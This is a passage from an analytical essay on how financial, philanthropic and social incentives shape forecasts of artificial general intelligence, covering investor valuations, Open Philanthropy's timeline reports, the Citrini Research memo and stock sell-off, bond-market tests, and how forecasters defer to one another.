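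Once investors have bought shares at a high valuation, the company has to justify it. In April 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, then a record for a private technology start-up. An investor in that round who hoped to triple their money needed OpenAI to become worth about $900 billion, or more if the company later issued new shares. A company selling only a modestly useful office assistant would struggle to justify that value, so OpenAI had a financial reason to keep AGI as its goal, whatever its leaders believed.

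In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that AGI attracts a distinct kind of hype. Hype here means promotion that raises expectations beyond the evidence available at the time. Ordinary hype is short-lived, and disappointment often follows. Deep hype consists of promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Because nobody can check these promises now, attention and investment can continue for much longer. AGI can seem close enough to justify investing now without anyone having to answer for a missed deadline.

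Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty that help sustain the promises, including uncertainty about what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. A vague goal appeals to many different investors, and promoters can redefine it after a disappointment. In this account, warnings of catastrophe also help sustain the promises, because they make the technology seem powerful and present its developers as guardians of humanity.

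The paper is theoretical. Belsunces Gonçalves interprets statements by industry leaders but does not measure how far they spread, who believed them or whether they changed anyone's investments. Belsunces Gonçalves claims that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but does not test this by comparing the dates of forecasts with the dates of funding rounds. Belsunces Gonçalves also calls AGI a fiction because "it is not technically feasible", which assumes an answer to a question that forecasters dispute.

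The idea that the promises are impossible to check fits only some of the forecasts that Belsunces Gonçalves cites:

| Date | Speaker | Forecast | When people can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | End of 2028, though one outcome cannot refute a 50% forecast |
| September 2024 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | 2030 if this means two thousand days, 2038 if it means five thousand |
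| October 2024 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Powerful AI as early as 2026, or much later | No clear date, since a late arrival would also fit |
| January 2025 | Altman | AI agents will soon join the workforce | Within a few years |
| June 2025 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | AGI will begin to arrive in 2030 | Early 2030s |

Altman's "few thousand days" and Amodei's open-ended range are good examples of deep hype. The other three forecasts are specific enough to be proved wrong, at least if everyone can agree on what counts as AGI. Anthropic has given a narrower date than Amodei did. Sarma and colleagues quote a March 2025 document in which the company told the US government to expect powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has already begun.

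Belsunces Gonçalves also describes AGI as an ever-receding horizon. Some older evidence supports this. An analysis of past predictions, cited by Sarma and colleagues, found that forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the prediction, although the dataset was small. But on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The expected wait fell from about fifty years to about seven, whereas a receding horizon would have left it roughly unchanged. Hype could have caused some of this shift, and the site's definition of AGI is easier to satisfy than many others. Still, promoters who wanted to avoid being checked would not bring the date closer.

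### A foundation that pays for forecasts

Philanthropic foundations must also decide which promises about AI to fund. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, commissioned its own research to help it decide. *Open Philanthropy Project*, a page of extracts from the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the foundation's funds at $20 billion and says it probably supplied most of the money in AI safety.

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, then on its staff, for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra estimated how much computing power training a system comparable to the human brain would take, then projected when someone could afford it as computing became cheaper and algorithms improved. The median estimate was around 2050. The foundation also published work by Joseph Carlsmith on how much computing the brain does and by Tom Davidson on how quickly AI might speed up its own development.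 Sarma and colleagues note that small changes in Cotra's biological assumptions can move the date by decades, and that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested the models.

The report's target was also more demanding than human-level AI. Cotra was forecasting "transformative" AI, which would raise the world economy's growth from 2–3% a year to about 20–30%. At that rate, the economy would double in less than four years. Someone could therefore expect AGI well before 2050 and still accept Cotra's date.

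Whether Open Philanthropy's forecasts controlled its grants is disputed. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) says that they did and that the forecasts were badly wrong. Yudkowsky recalls staff saying that Cotra's timelines and Carlsmith's estimate of about a 5% risk of catastrophe were typical of the foundation's view, and that this view would affect whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, received money. Yudkowsky was writing as a disappointed applicant, but openly asked insiders for contrary evidence.

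Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, answered a related charge against researchers there by sharing the results of a private exercise from 2017. The eight participants' median dates for AGI ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another Oxford researcher, saw Open Philanthropy's reports as honest attempts to set out its reasoning for others to criticise, but conceded that it was somewhat confusing for a large funder to publish them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter thought that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines shorter than thirty years and risks higher than 10%, because staff believed they could do more good in those scenarios.

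That policy can make sense even for a funder who thinks short timelines are unlikely. Suppose a funder gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years and an 80% chance of arriving later. If it arrives early, few other people will have had time to work on safety, so a grant made now might do five times as much good as it would if AGI arrived later. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 5 = 1 for a grant that helps only if AGI comes early, and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for one that helps only if it comes late, so the funder should choose the first. An outsider who sees only the grants may wrongly conclude that the funder expects AGI within ten years.

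A funder can also change what a field appears to believe without persuading anyone. In a field of a hundred researchers, half might expect AGI within ten years. If a foundation funds 60% of that half and 20% of the other, it supports thirty people with short timelines and ten with long ones. If the rest leave for other work, a survey of the field will find that 75% expect AGI within ten years. When the foundation then consults experts, it will mostly hear from people it chose to fund. A funder that preferred long timelines would shift the survey the other way, which is roughly Yudkowsky's complaint.

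Funders can also take advice from people who work in the field they fund. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, wrote that the technical advisers he had spoken to most about AI were close friends, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who both later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky warned that these advisers were not a representative sample and that relying heavily on them was risky. In 2017 the foundation also gave money to OpenAI, so it supported both a developer of AI and people forecasting its arrival.

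But a funder's choices may have little to do with timelines. In the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, says that the foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, became more worried about reputation from about 2023. According to Habryka, a project then had to be both good and obviously safe for Moskovitz's image. The podcast's introduction calls the account pretty one-sided.

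### From an essay to an investment fund

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay whose case for AGI by 2027 rests on combining trends. Developers were training their best models with about three times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms were having a similar effect, so together they made training roughly ten times more effective every year. OpenAI had gone from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in four years, which Aschenbrenner compared to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He argued that another four years of the same trends would bring a similar leap.

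The essay also contained an investment case. If the trends continued, developers would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and Aschenbrenner expected a single computing cluster to cost a trillion dollars by about 2030. Companies that sell chips and electricity could profit long before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived. Aschenbrenner then started a fund, named after the essay, to invest on this basis.

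Like any investor, Aschenbrenner now stood to gain if more people accepted the argument. But a fund's failure is much easier to see than an essay's. As the opening section described, this fund lost about two thirds of its value in July 2026 after reportedly borrowing heavily. The loss was poor evidence against the essay's main forecast, because the fund's results depended on share prices over a few months and the forecast concerned what AI would be able to do in 2027. If the fund's investments were worth four times its investors' own money, a fall of only about one sixth in those investments would have produced that loss. Borrowing magnifies gains in the same way, so a good year would have been equally poor evidence that AGI was near.

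### Do incentives favour short timelines?

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that social pressures were systematically making people expect AGI too soon. Taylor did not think most of the people involved were consciously lying, and did not claim to be certain that AGI was more than twenty years away.

Taylor argued that a project leader who wants a large grant has to claim that the project will be worth it, and that AI projects sound more valuable if AGI is close. He gave an example from neuroscience. In 2009, Henry Markram predicted a simulation of the human brain within ten years. His Human Brain Project later won a huge amount of European funding but did not produce the simulation. Taylor also thought that people were exaggerating the danger of a rival reaching AGI first, much as Americans had exaggerated the danger of the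 Fifth Generation.

The argument also covered how the field treated its critics. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in 1965, many colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology avoided being seen at lunch with him. More than fifty years later, researchers told the critic Gary Marcus that pointing out the limits of current methods was easy and that he should offer something better. If critics must propose their own route to AGI before anyone listens, people who think no such route is in sight will go unheard. Secrecy makes this worse, because some organisations said they had reasons to expect AGI soon but could not reveal them for fear of speeding it up, so outsiders could not examine those reasons.

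Critics replied that an equally persuasive essay could be written about pressure towards long timelines. Academic researchers remembered earlier collapses in AI funding, known as AI winters, and worried that more hype would lead to another. Predicting a distant date for AGI sounded more respectable, and several of the field's best-known scientists had publicly said it was far off. Many of the people arguing for short timelines worked at nonprofits and had no AI product to sell. Taylor had given examples of pressure towards short timelines but had not tried to weigh them against pressure towards long ones.

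Nonprofits have incentives too, since an organisation that advises on dangers becomes more valuable when people think the danger is close. But two accounts involving Open Philanthropy describe pressure against short timelines. A LessWrong commenter recalls a private talk in 2018 at which people close to the foundation said they took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared other organisations would hear that AI was important and ignore the warnings about risk. The foundation later ran a contest for essays challenging its views on AI, and Yudkowsky says all the prize money went to critics who argued for longer timelines or lower risk.

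Yudkowsky suspected that professional forecasters had also learned to tell the foundation that AI was further away and less dangerous. Another commenter disagreed, citing forecasts of training costs. Cotra's 2020 report had predicted a billion-dollar training run by 2025. In 2022 a group of superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost only $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050. The commenter argued that if the foundation had been choosing forecasters who agreed with it, it would have chosen ones who predicted higher spending. A simpler explanation is that hardly anyone, inside or outside the foundation, expected AI spending to grow so fast.

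The critics were right that Taylor had not established the overall direction of the bias. One commenter who was wary of AI hype in 2019 wrote six years later that its promoters had been right about AI's importance, whatever their motives. But the pressures Taylor described were real. They are strongest for people who need new investors, while fear of looking foolish matters more to a professor with a permanent job. Anyone correcting for bias should therefore adjust different people's forecasts in different directions.

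### What a large bet reveals

Sarma and colleagues treat investment by technology companies as an implicit forecast by people with "skin in the game", because repeating a forecast is free while building a data centre costs billions. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that was the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade, roughly one six-hundredth of what the four companies planned to spend in a year.

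Yet a company's forecasts and its spending are not independent evidence. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms investing the most are often the ones predicting AGI soonest. If a chief executive's belief leads to both a public forecast and a new data centre, an observer who counts them separately counts one belief twice. The forecast may also help raise money for the data centre, and the data centre makes the forecast look more credible.

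Sarma and colleagues are not entirely consistent about capital investment. They describe it as circular, then rate it a highly robust signal, defining robustness as consistency and independence. They also disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of their review, while people directed, checked and revised the text. This makes the review a little less independent of those companies, though it does not make the findings wrong.

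Companies could be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI even if they think AGI will probably not arrive soon. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres that will return $1 trillion if AGI arrives within five years and nothing if it does not. The investment is worthwhile if the chance of AGI is above 10%. If ordinary customers would pay $60 billion to use the data centres anyway, the company risks only $40 billion, and the threshold falls to about 4%. It falls further if the company fears losing its existing business to a rival that reaches AGI first.

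Such bets still carry some information. A company that thought AGI impossible and expected few ordinary customers for AI would have no good reason to build the data centres, unless it could profit by convincing others otherwise before the truth came out. The best evidence comes from people who risk their own money and whose bets are too small to move the market. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion says some of Open Philanthropy's advisers earned unusually high returns by betting that AI would progress faster than the markets expected. Their purchases were presumably too small to cause the boom, so their profits suggest they saw something most investors missed. The commenter gives no figures, though, and people whose bets failed have less reason to mention them.

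## How stories about AI spread among companies and stock investors

Companies with publicly traded shares have to explain their results in writing every year, whereas foundations can keep their reasons private. The companies' share prices are also public, so researchers can compare what managers write about the future with what their companies do next and how investors react.

### What optimistic companies do next

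Companies listed on American stock exchanges file an annual report called a 10-K, in which managers give their view of what is driving the business. Many also hold quarterly conference calls with investors. *The Macroeconomics of Narratives* (Flynn and Sastry, 2024) uses the text of both to test Shiller's idea that contagious stories move the economy. It covers 10-Ks from 1995 to 2018, which give about 100,000 observations, each for one company in one year, and a smaller set of calls from 2002 to 2014.

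To measure optimism, they counted positive and negative words, using lists that other researchers had compiled for financial documents. In a 10-K, for example, "liability" is an accounting term and not bad news. They put the two counts on a common scale and subtracted the negative from the positive. A company counts as optimistic in a given year if its score is above the median for the whole sample. The score captures only tone, so a company's optimism might be about AI, oil prices or no specific subject.

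Flynn and Sastry then compared each company with itself in other years and with the rest of its industry in the same year. Optimistic companies increased their workforce by about 3.6 percentage points more in a year than pessimistic ones. The gap shrinks to 3.1 points after allowing for productivity and past employment, and to 2.5 after also allowing for debt, share returns and valuation. *How Animal Spirits Affect the Economy* (Flynn and Sastry, 2025), a summary for an International Monetary Fund magazine, gives the gap as 2.6 points.

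Optimistic companies' productivity did not rise afterwards, and their profitability and share returns fell, which suggests that their managers had not simply foreseen good times. Companies tend to become optimistic after doing well, so some of the fall in profitability may be a return to normal after unusually good years, but even then managers would have hired for growth that did not come.

Optimistic companies were also about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to make an overoptimistic forecast of their own sales. Managers in the data usually forecast too low, perhaps because beating a forecast looks better than missing it, so Flynn and Sastry count a forecast as overoptimistic if it was high compared with the typical error. Some of these forecasts were therefore still below actual sales.

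The most convincing evidence that tone affects hiring comes from changes of chief executive. When a chief executive dies, falls ill or retires voluntarily, the successor may have a different outlook for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. In those years, optimism was associated with 2.5 to 4 points of extra hiring, similar to the full sample.

### Does optimism pass from company to company?

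To measure contagion, Flynn and Sastry estimated how a company's chance of being optimistic depends on the previous year:

chance of optimism = 0.21 × own optimism + 0.29 × share of companies that were optimistic + 0.80 × economic growth + the company's usual level.

If the share of optimistic companies rises from 50% to 60%, each company becomes about 3 percentage points more likely to be optimistic a year later. Within a single industry, the increase is almost the same, at 2.8 points. Both estimates barely change after allowing for economic growth in the two years before and after, which makes it less likely that companies were just responding to the same boom.

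The industry estimate is more reliable than the estimate for the whole economy, which relies on only about two decades of data. In any year, the same events also affect every company. When Flynn and Sastry allow for this, the margin of error for the whole-economy estimate triples and they can no longer rule out a true value of zero. They can still rule it out for the industry estimate after the same adjustment. However, the industry estimate could still reflect news that growth figures don't capture, such as a new drug that improves the prospects of several companies at once.

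Large companies may have more influence than small ones. Flynn and Sastry found that when big companies' tone became more optimistic for reasons that neither their industry's circumstances nor their own finances explained, other companies across the economy became more optimistic the following year. But the same test found no clear effect within industries, which is surprising if companies mainly copy their competitors. *Granular Sentiments*, by Jamilov, Kohlhas and colleagues (2026), instead emphasizes a company's place in the supply chain. In its model, mood changes at the fifth of companies closest to the final consumer explain 70% of the economic fluctuations that come from sentiment. If the model is right, a supermarket chain's view of AI might matter more than a chipmaker's. An earlier version of the paper traced 60% of the variation in American sentiment and output to fewer than fifty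 companies, which were not unusually large.

In their magazine article, Flynn and Sastry write that when one company starts talking up AI, others seem to follow. Their technical paper gives this little support. To measure AI talk, they used a chapter of Shiller's 2020 book that covers the fear that automation and AI will replace almost all jobs. They counted how often the chapter's hundred most typical words appeared in the 10-Ks. The most common include "replace", "worker" and "machine", but also "appear", "show" and "question". This AI narrative was the least contagious of the 38 they analysed, with a figure of 0.15. Words from the chapter on the gold standard scored 0.96, although few companies were probably debating whether to back the dollar with gold after 1995. So the word lists probably pick up changes in business vocabulary as well as the spread of stories.

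The data also end four years before ChatGPT. Flynn and Sastry tested only whether general optimism was justified, not whether companies enthusiastic about AI go on to disappoint. To test that, someone would have to score filings from after 2022 for AI enthusiasm and follow the companies' profits for several years.

Flynn and Sastry estimate that falling optimism caused 32% of the lost output in the recession of the early 2000s, which followed the collapse of dot-com shares, and 18% in the recession of 2007 to 2009. These estimates depend heavily on how much one company's spending increases demand for other companies' products. Under other assumptions they tried, the share for the early 2000s falls as low as 9%.

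### A memo from June 2028

Share prices can react to a story within hours, whereas companies change their tone over years. The best-known recent case is a Citrini Research scenario that unsettled investors in February 2026. James van Geelen, who runs the firm, wrote it with Alap Shah, and they published it on Sunday, 22 February. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* describes Shah as an AI entrepreneur and investor.

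Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) takes the form of a memo dated 30 June 2028 that looks back on an economic crisis. The crisis unfolds as follows:

1. In late 2025, AI agents become good enough at programming for a competent developer to copy a business software product in weeks. Customers use this to demand discounts.
2. Those customers also lay off staff and cancel software licences, which they buy per employee. The software companies lay off their own staff and spend the savings on AI.
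3. Ordinary people let AI agents do their shopping. The agents compare every price and avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments, so DoorDash, Mastercard and American Express lose business.
4. White-collar workers, who account for about three quarters of non-essential spending in the memo, lose their jobs or take worse-paid ones and spend less.
5. Companies with falling sales cut more jobs and buy more AI, and the process repeats.

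The memo's scenario leads to the 10.2% unemployment and 38% stock-market fall mentioned in the opening section. The memo includes invented news headlines about real companies, with dates and percentages, so an investor could read it as a list of shares to sell.

The memo was written by people who were optimistic about AI. They asked what would happen if they were right about the technology and the result was bad for the economy. Anyone persuaded by the memo therefore also had to accept its premise of fast progress.

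### One Monday, several causes

On the Monday when the Dow fell 822 points, the S&P 500, a broader index of large American companies, fell 1%. Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a newsletter on financial technology, attributes the whole fall in the Dow to the memo. But Choe's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026), an Associated Press report from that afternoon, leads with tariffs and does not mention the memo. President Trump had announced on Saturday that a new tariff on imports would be 15%, up from the 10% announced on Friday.

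Several other things happened that day. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) lists the losses stock by stock, and Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk* reports what CNBC was hearing from trading floors.

| Company | Fall | Explanation given at the time |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | News that Anthropic's Claude can help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language |
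| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | An Anthropic tool that finds security flaws in code |
| KKR | 8.9% | Its stakes in software companies |
| Capital One | 8.8% | Fear that AI will reduce spending by high earners |
| American Express | 7.2% | The same fear, with traders citing the memo |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | The memo, according to Linas |
| Williams-Sonoma | 6.0% | Tariffs on imported goods |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | A snowstorm |

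IBM's shares fell $33.78, which took about 200 points off the Dow, a quarter of the index's total fall. Reporters attributed IBM's fall to Anthropic's announcement. The Dow depends on the sum of thirty share prices, and at the time each dollar off one of them lowered the index by roughly six points. American Express fell $24.94, which took off about another 150 points.

The timing of the fall is only weak evidence of its cause. Edwards (2026), in *Stocks sell off as traders wake up*, reported early that morning that contracts on the S&P 500 were down 0.22% on the tariff news. Sosnick (2026), writing for Interactive Brokers, was surprised to see the index open almost unchanged and rise briefly before fears about AI took hold. This suggests tariffs were not the main reason for the later fall. However, Trump also threatened further tariffs that morning, and investors had been able to read the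 memo since Sunday.

Economists usually estimate the effect of news on a share by subtracting the share's normal response to the market. If American Express normally moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the S&P 500, the market's fall explains 1.2 points of its 7.2% loss. The other 6 points could reflect any news that affected the company that day. But COBOL and tariffs are poor explanations for a card company falling seven times as far as the market, and one of the memo's main arguments was that AI would stop high earners spending. The card companies are therefore the best evidence that the memo had an effect.

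Investors were already nervous before the memo. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, described a similar wave of selling ten days earlier, on 12 February, when the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, more than it fell after the memo. The memo probably pointed investors who already feared AI to other stocks to sell. It may also have pushed the whole market down somewhat, but one day's prices aren't enough to tell by how much.

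### The rebuttals

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied two days after the memo appeared with *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by Frank Flight. Flight accepts that AI may help to improve itself but denies that companies must therefore adopt it at the same pace. Adoption of new technologies has usually followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the remaining users have less to gain. Survey data on how many people used AI for work every day looked stable, without the surge that mass replacement of workers would require.

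Flight also proposed a limit that the memo leaves out. If companies replace workers very quickly, they need far more computing power, and its price rises. Once a task costs more to do by computer than by a person, they stop replacing people. This limit would apply only if demand for computing grows faster than supply and efficiency. Citrini assumed instead that AI keeps getting cheaper.

Another objection came from national accounting. A country's output equals the sum of consumer spending, investment, government spending, and exports minus imports. If output grows from 100 to 103 while consumer spending falls from 70 to 65, the other items must rise by 8 in total. Flight is right that output cannot boom while all demand collapses, but workers can still lose out. The increase of 8 could come from investment in data centres, and technology companies in the memo keep spending heavily on them.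 Flight concedes that workers' share of income could collapse if machines can replace nearly all of them, but expects owners to spend or reinvest their profits and governments to step in.

Others treated the memo mainly as a story. Daly's *The Convergence Problem* lists several replies. The economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds*, and the economics writer Noah Smith called the scenario "just a scary story". The journalist Casey Newton thought it remarkable that a firm as large as Citadel Securities had felt the need to answer a Substack post.

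Unemployment was 4.28% when Flight wrote. It had fallen to 4.0% by November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). This fits Flight's view, but it is weak evidence against the memo, in which the headline rate also stays fairly stable through late 2026 and jumps later. Figures from 2027 will be a much better test of the memo's scenario.

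### Selling on a story one doubts

The opening section compared the sell-off to a bank run. John Maynard Keynes gave a more general account in 1936, when he likened professional investing to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average choice, so a sensible competitor ignores their own taste and guesses what others will pick, knowing that the others are guessing too.

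A trader might think the memo is nonsense and be sure that a delivery company's share is worth its current price of $100, but expect others to sell tomorrow and push the price down to $94. The trader would then make $6 by selling today and buying back tomorrow. If every trader privately doubts the memo but expects the rest to sell, they all sell and the price falls.

The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin worked out a simple version in 2002. Each trader has some private research and has also seen a public report that everyone else has seen. Let β be the precision of the private research (one divided by the variance of its error), α the precision of the public report, and r the importance of matching other traders, from 0 to 1. The weight a rational trader gives the public report is

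α/(α + β(1 − r)).

If the private research is four times as precise as the report (α = 1 and β = 4), a trader who cares only about a company's true value (r = 0) gives the report a weight of 20%. If matching other traders makes up 80% of what matters to the trader (r = 0.8), the weight rises to 56%. This is because the report is now a better guide to what other traders will do, though it is no more accurate.

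Because traders try to guess how other traders will react, a widely shared story can move prices more than its evidence justifies, and so can a viral rebuttal. This also limits what we can infer from the epidemic model described earlier, because a trader can pass on a story's effects without believing it. But the incentive to guess depends on how soon someone intends to sell. A pension fund that plans to hold a share for twenty years has little reason to care about tomorrow's price, and it can profit by buying from frightened traders. If a fall came only from traders guessing about one another, it should mostly reverse once they discover that few of them believed the story.

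Companies face a similar problem. A company with a pessimistic manager may still hire more people if optimistic companies are buying more of its products. In Flynn and Sastry's main estimates, these extra orders nearly double the direct effect of optimism on output. Unlike the trader's guess, this optimism partly fulfils itself, because it leads to real orders. They also calculate that unfounded optimism can leave people better off by encouraging companies with little competition to produce more.

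### What prices can show about belief

Share prices can fall even when investors have not become more doubtful about AI. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq index fell 147 points on 14 September 2026 after AI executives called for slower development. An investor might have sold because the warning convinced them that AI was advancing dangerously fast, or because they expected a slowdown to reduce technology companies' profits. To distinguish these reasons, researchers have to combine many days of prices with a theory of how each belief would affect prices.

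Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested whether investors demand extra returns for holding shares sensitive to news about AI's dangers. Shen used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025, sorted their recurring topics into types of risk, and found enough news to track four: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and a broad group that includes job losses, inequality and environmental damage. For each type, Shen measured how strongly each company's shares moved on days with unexpectedly heavy coverage of it, and checked whether the more sensitive shares earned higher average returns.

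Of the four types of AI risk tested, only misinformation gave a reliable result. The shares most sensitive to it returned about 0.5% a month more than the least sensitive, or 6–7% a year, after allowing for other common explanations. But the "misinformation" label is misleading, because coverage in this group peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. Shen concludes that investors were probably responding to how clear AI policy was. That interpretation came after the results, and testing four types of risk gave a fair chance of one false positive. The result held in all thirty versions of the main test, though these reuse the same data, so they are not independent.

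The test found no reliable extra return for the group that includes job losses. This doesn't mean that investors thought mass unemployment unlikely, because the test measures only compensation for a risk that investors can't avoid by holding many different shares. It can miss a danger that investors take seriously if news about it helps some companies and hurts others. For example, a report on automation might lower the shares of a staffing agency and raise those of a chipmaker. The group also mixes job losses with electricity use and pollution, and the data end two months before the Citrini memo.

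Interest rates offer a more direct test of whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

interest rate = ρ + γg,

where ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of people's consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, the rate is 3%. Expecting human extinction would also raise it, because nobody has much reason to save for a future that may not come.

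In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that long-term interest rates were far too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI within thirty years, whether it went well or badly. The argument is appealing because bond markets are enormous and anyone who knew better could make money by betting against them.

However, the test can detect only fairly confident beliefs. If buyers of a ten-year bond were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 20% in the bond's last two years, the formula would raise its interest rate by 3.6 percentage points. If they gave the jump a 10% chance, the rate would rise by only about 0.3 points, which inflation or government borrowing could easily hide. So low rates are good evidence that bond investors were not counting on explosive growth, but many of them may still have thought it possible.

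The formula also assumes that the people who buy bonds share in the growth. In the Citrini memo, AI advances very quickly, but workers lose income, and the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2%. An investor who expected that future would buy bonds, pushing rates down. The actual rate fell from 4.08% to 4.03% on the Monday after the memo, though trade tensions could explain such a small move equally well.

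Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors either expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. Neither reading fits the idea that each new model persuaded investors that an explosion of growth was near.

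Bond prices also depend on what investors expect other investors to believe, as in Keynes's beauty contest. A fund manager might be convinced that AGI will arrive in 2035 and that interest rates will eventually rise sharply. But betting on this costs money every year until other investors agree, and the manager's clients may leave long before then.

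## How forecasters and developers adopt each other's views

People who forecast AI consult one another because a serious forecast takes months of work, and somebody they trust has usually done one already. Everyone defers on most subjects, adopting another person's estimate because they trust that person's judgement, and this is often sensible. But when people pass on an estimate without saying where it came from, listeners may count the same evidence twice.

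### Whom forecasters trusted in 2022

In October 2022 Sam Clarke asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people had discussed the dangers of advanced AI for years, whose timelines they relied on most. Ninety-one people answered, naming up to three sources each. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports that respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written Open Philanthropy's 2020 forecast, each at least twice as often as any other source. The next most common answers were Daniel Kokotajlo (who now leads the AI Futures Project), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky.

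Clarke and McCaffary put the views of Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster with Cotra's 2020 model because they all depended on similar assumptions or arguments. A commenter suspected that the survey also missed indirect deference. For example, a respondent who named a well-informed friend might have been getting Cotra's estimate through that friend.

The results are a fairly rough list of the names that mattered to one community in 2022. Anyone who saw the forum post could respond, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of forum users relied on Cotra, let alone what share of AI researchers did. People with their own forecasts may have been more willing to answer. Respondents may also have exaggerated their independence, because people on these forums admire those who think for themselves. One commenter proposed renaming the results "Who do people claim to defer to?"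 The survey didn't measure how much weight respondents gave each source, and respondents had to decide for themselves when a view they had formed by reading someone else's argument counted as their own.

Cotra later wrote that she too now deferred heavily on timelines, to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. She explained that they understood the main arguments as well as she did and had far more practical experience with the newest AI, which she did not use regularly in her work. Anyone who had named Cotra in 2022 and still followed her was by then relying on Greenblatt and METR, perhaps without knowing it.

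Cotra has since joined METR, and its measurements have changed her mind. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 24 hours. Weeks later METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained why she now thought her forecast was much too conservative, but warned that the true figure for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

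### How one group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecast revisions with reasons, which makes it the best source for following how forecasters change their minds. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was 2031. Both then moved their dates later, and afterwards moved them earlier again.

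| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 | Probably during 2027 |

An automated coder is AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The superhuman AI researcher described in the opening section is harder to build, because it also has to choose what to study and interpret the results. So Lifland's November forecast for the harder milestone was years earlier than his August forecast for the easier one.

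*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the April revision. METR had released a new version of its task-length measurements and tested three new models, and progress looked faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for task lengths from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need to manage, from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

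That last change was a personal judgement, and it brings the date forward by roughly six months, out of a total shift of about a year and a half. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, at four months each. The group's full model lets growth speed up, which would make the effect smaller. The group also mentioned the rapidly growing revenue of AI companies, and gave only a little weight to company researchers who said automation was coming even sooner.

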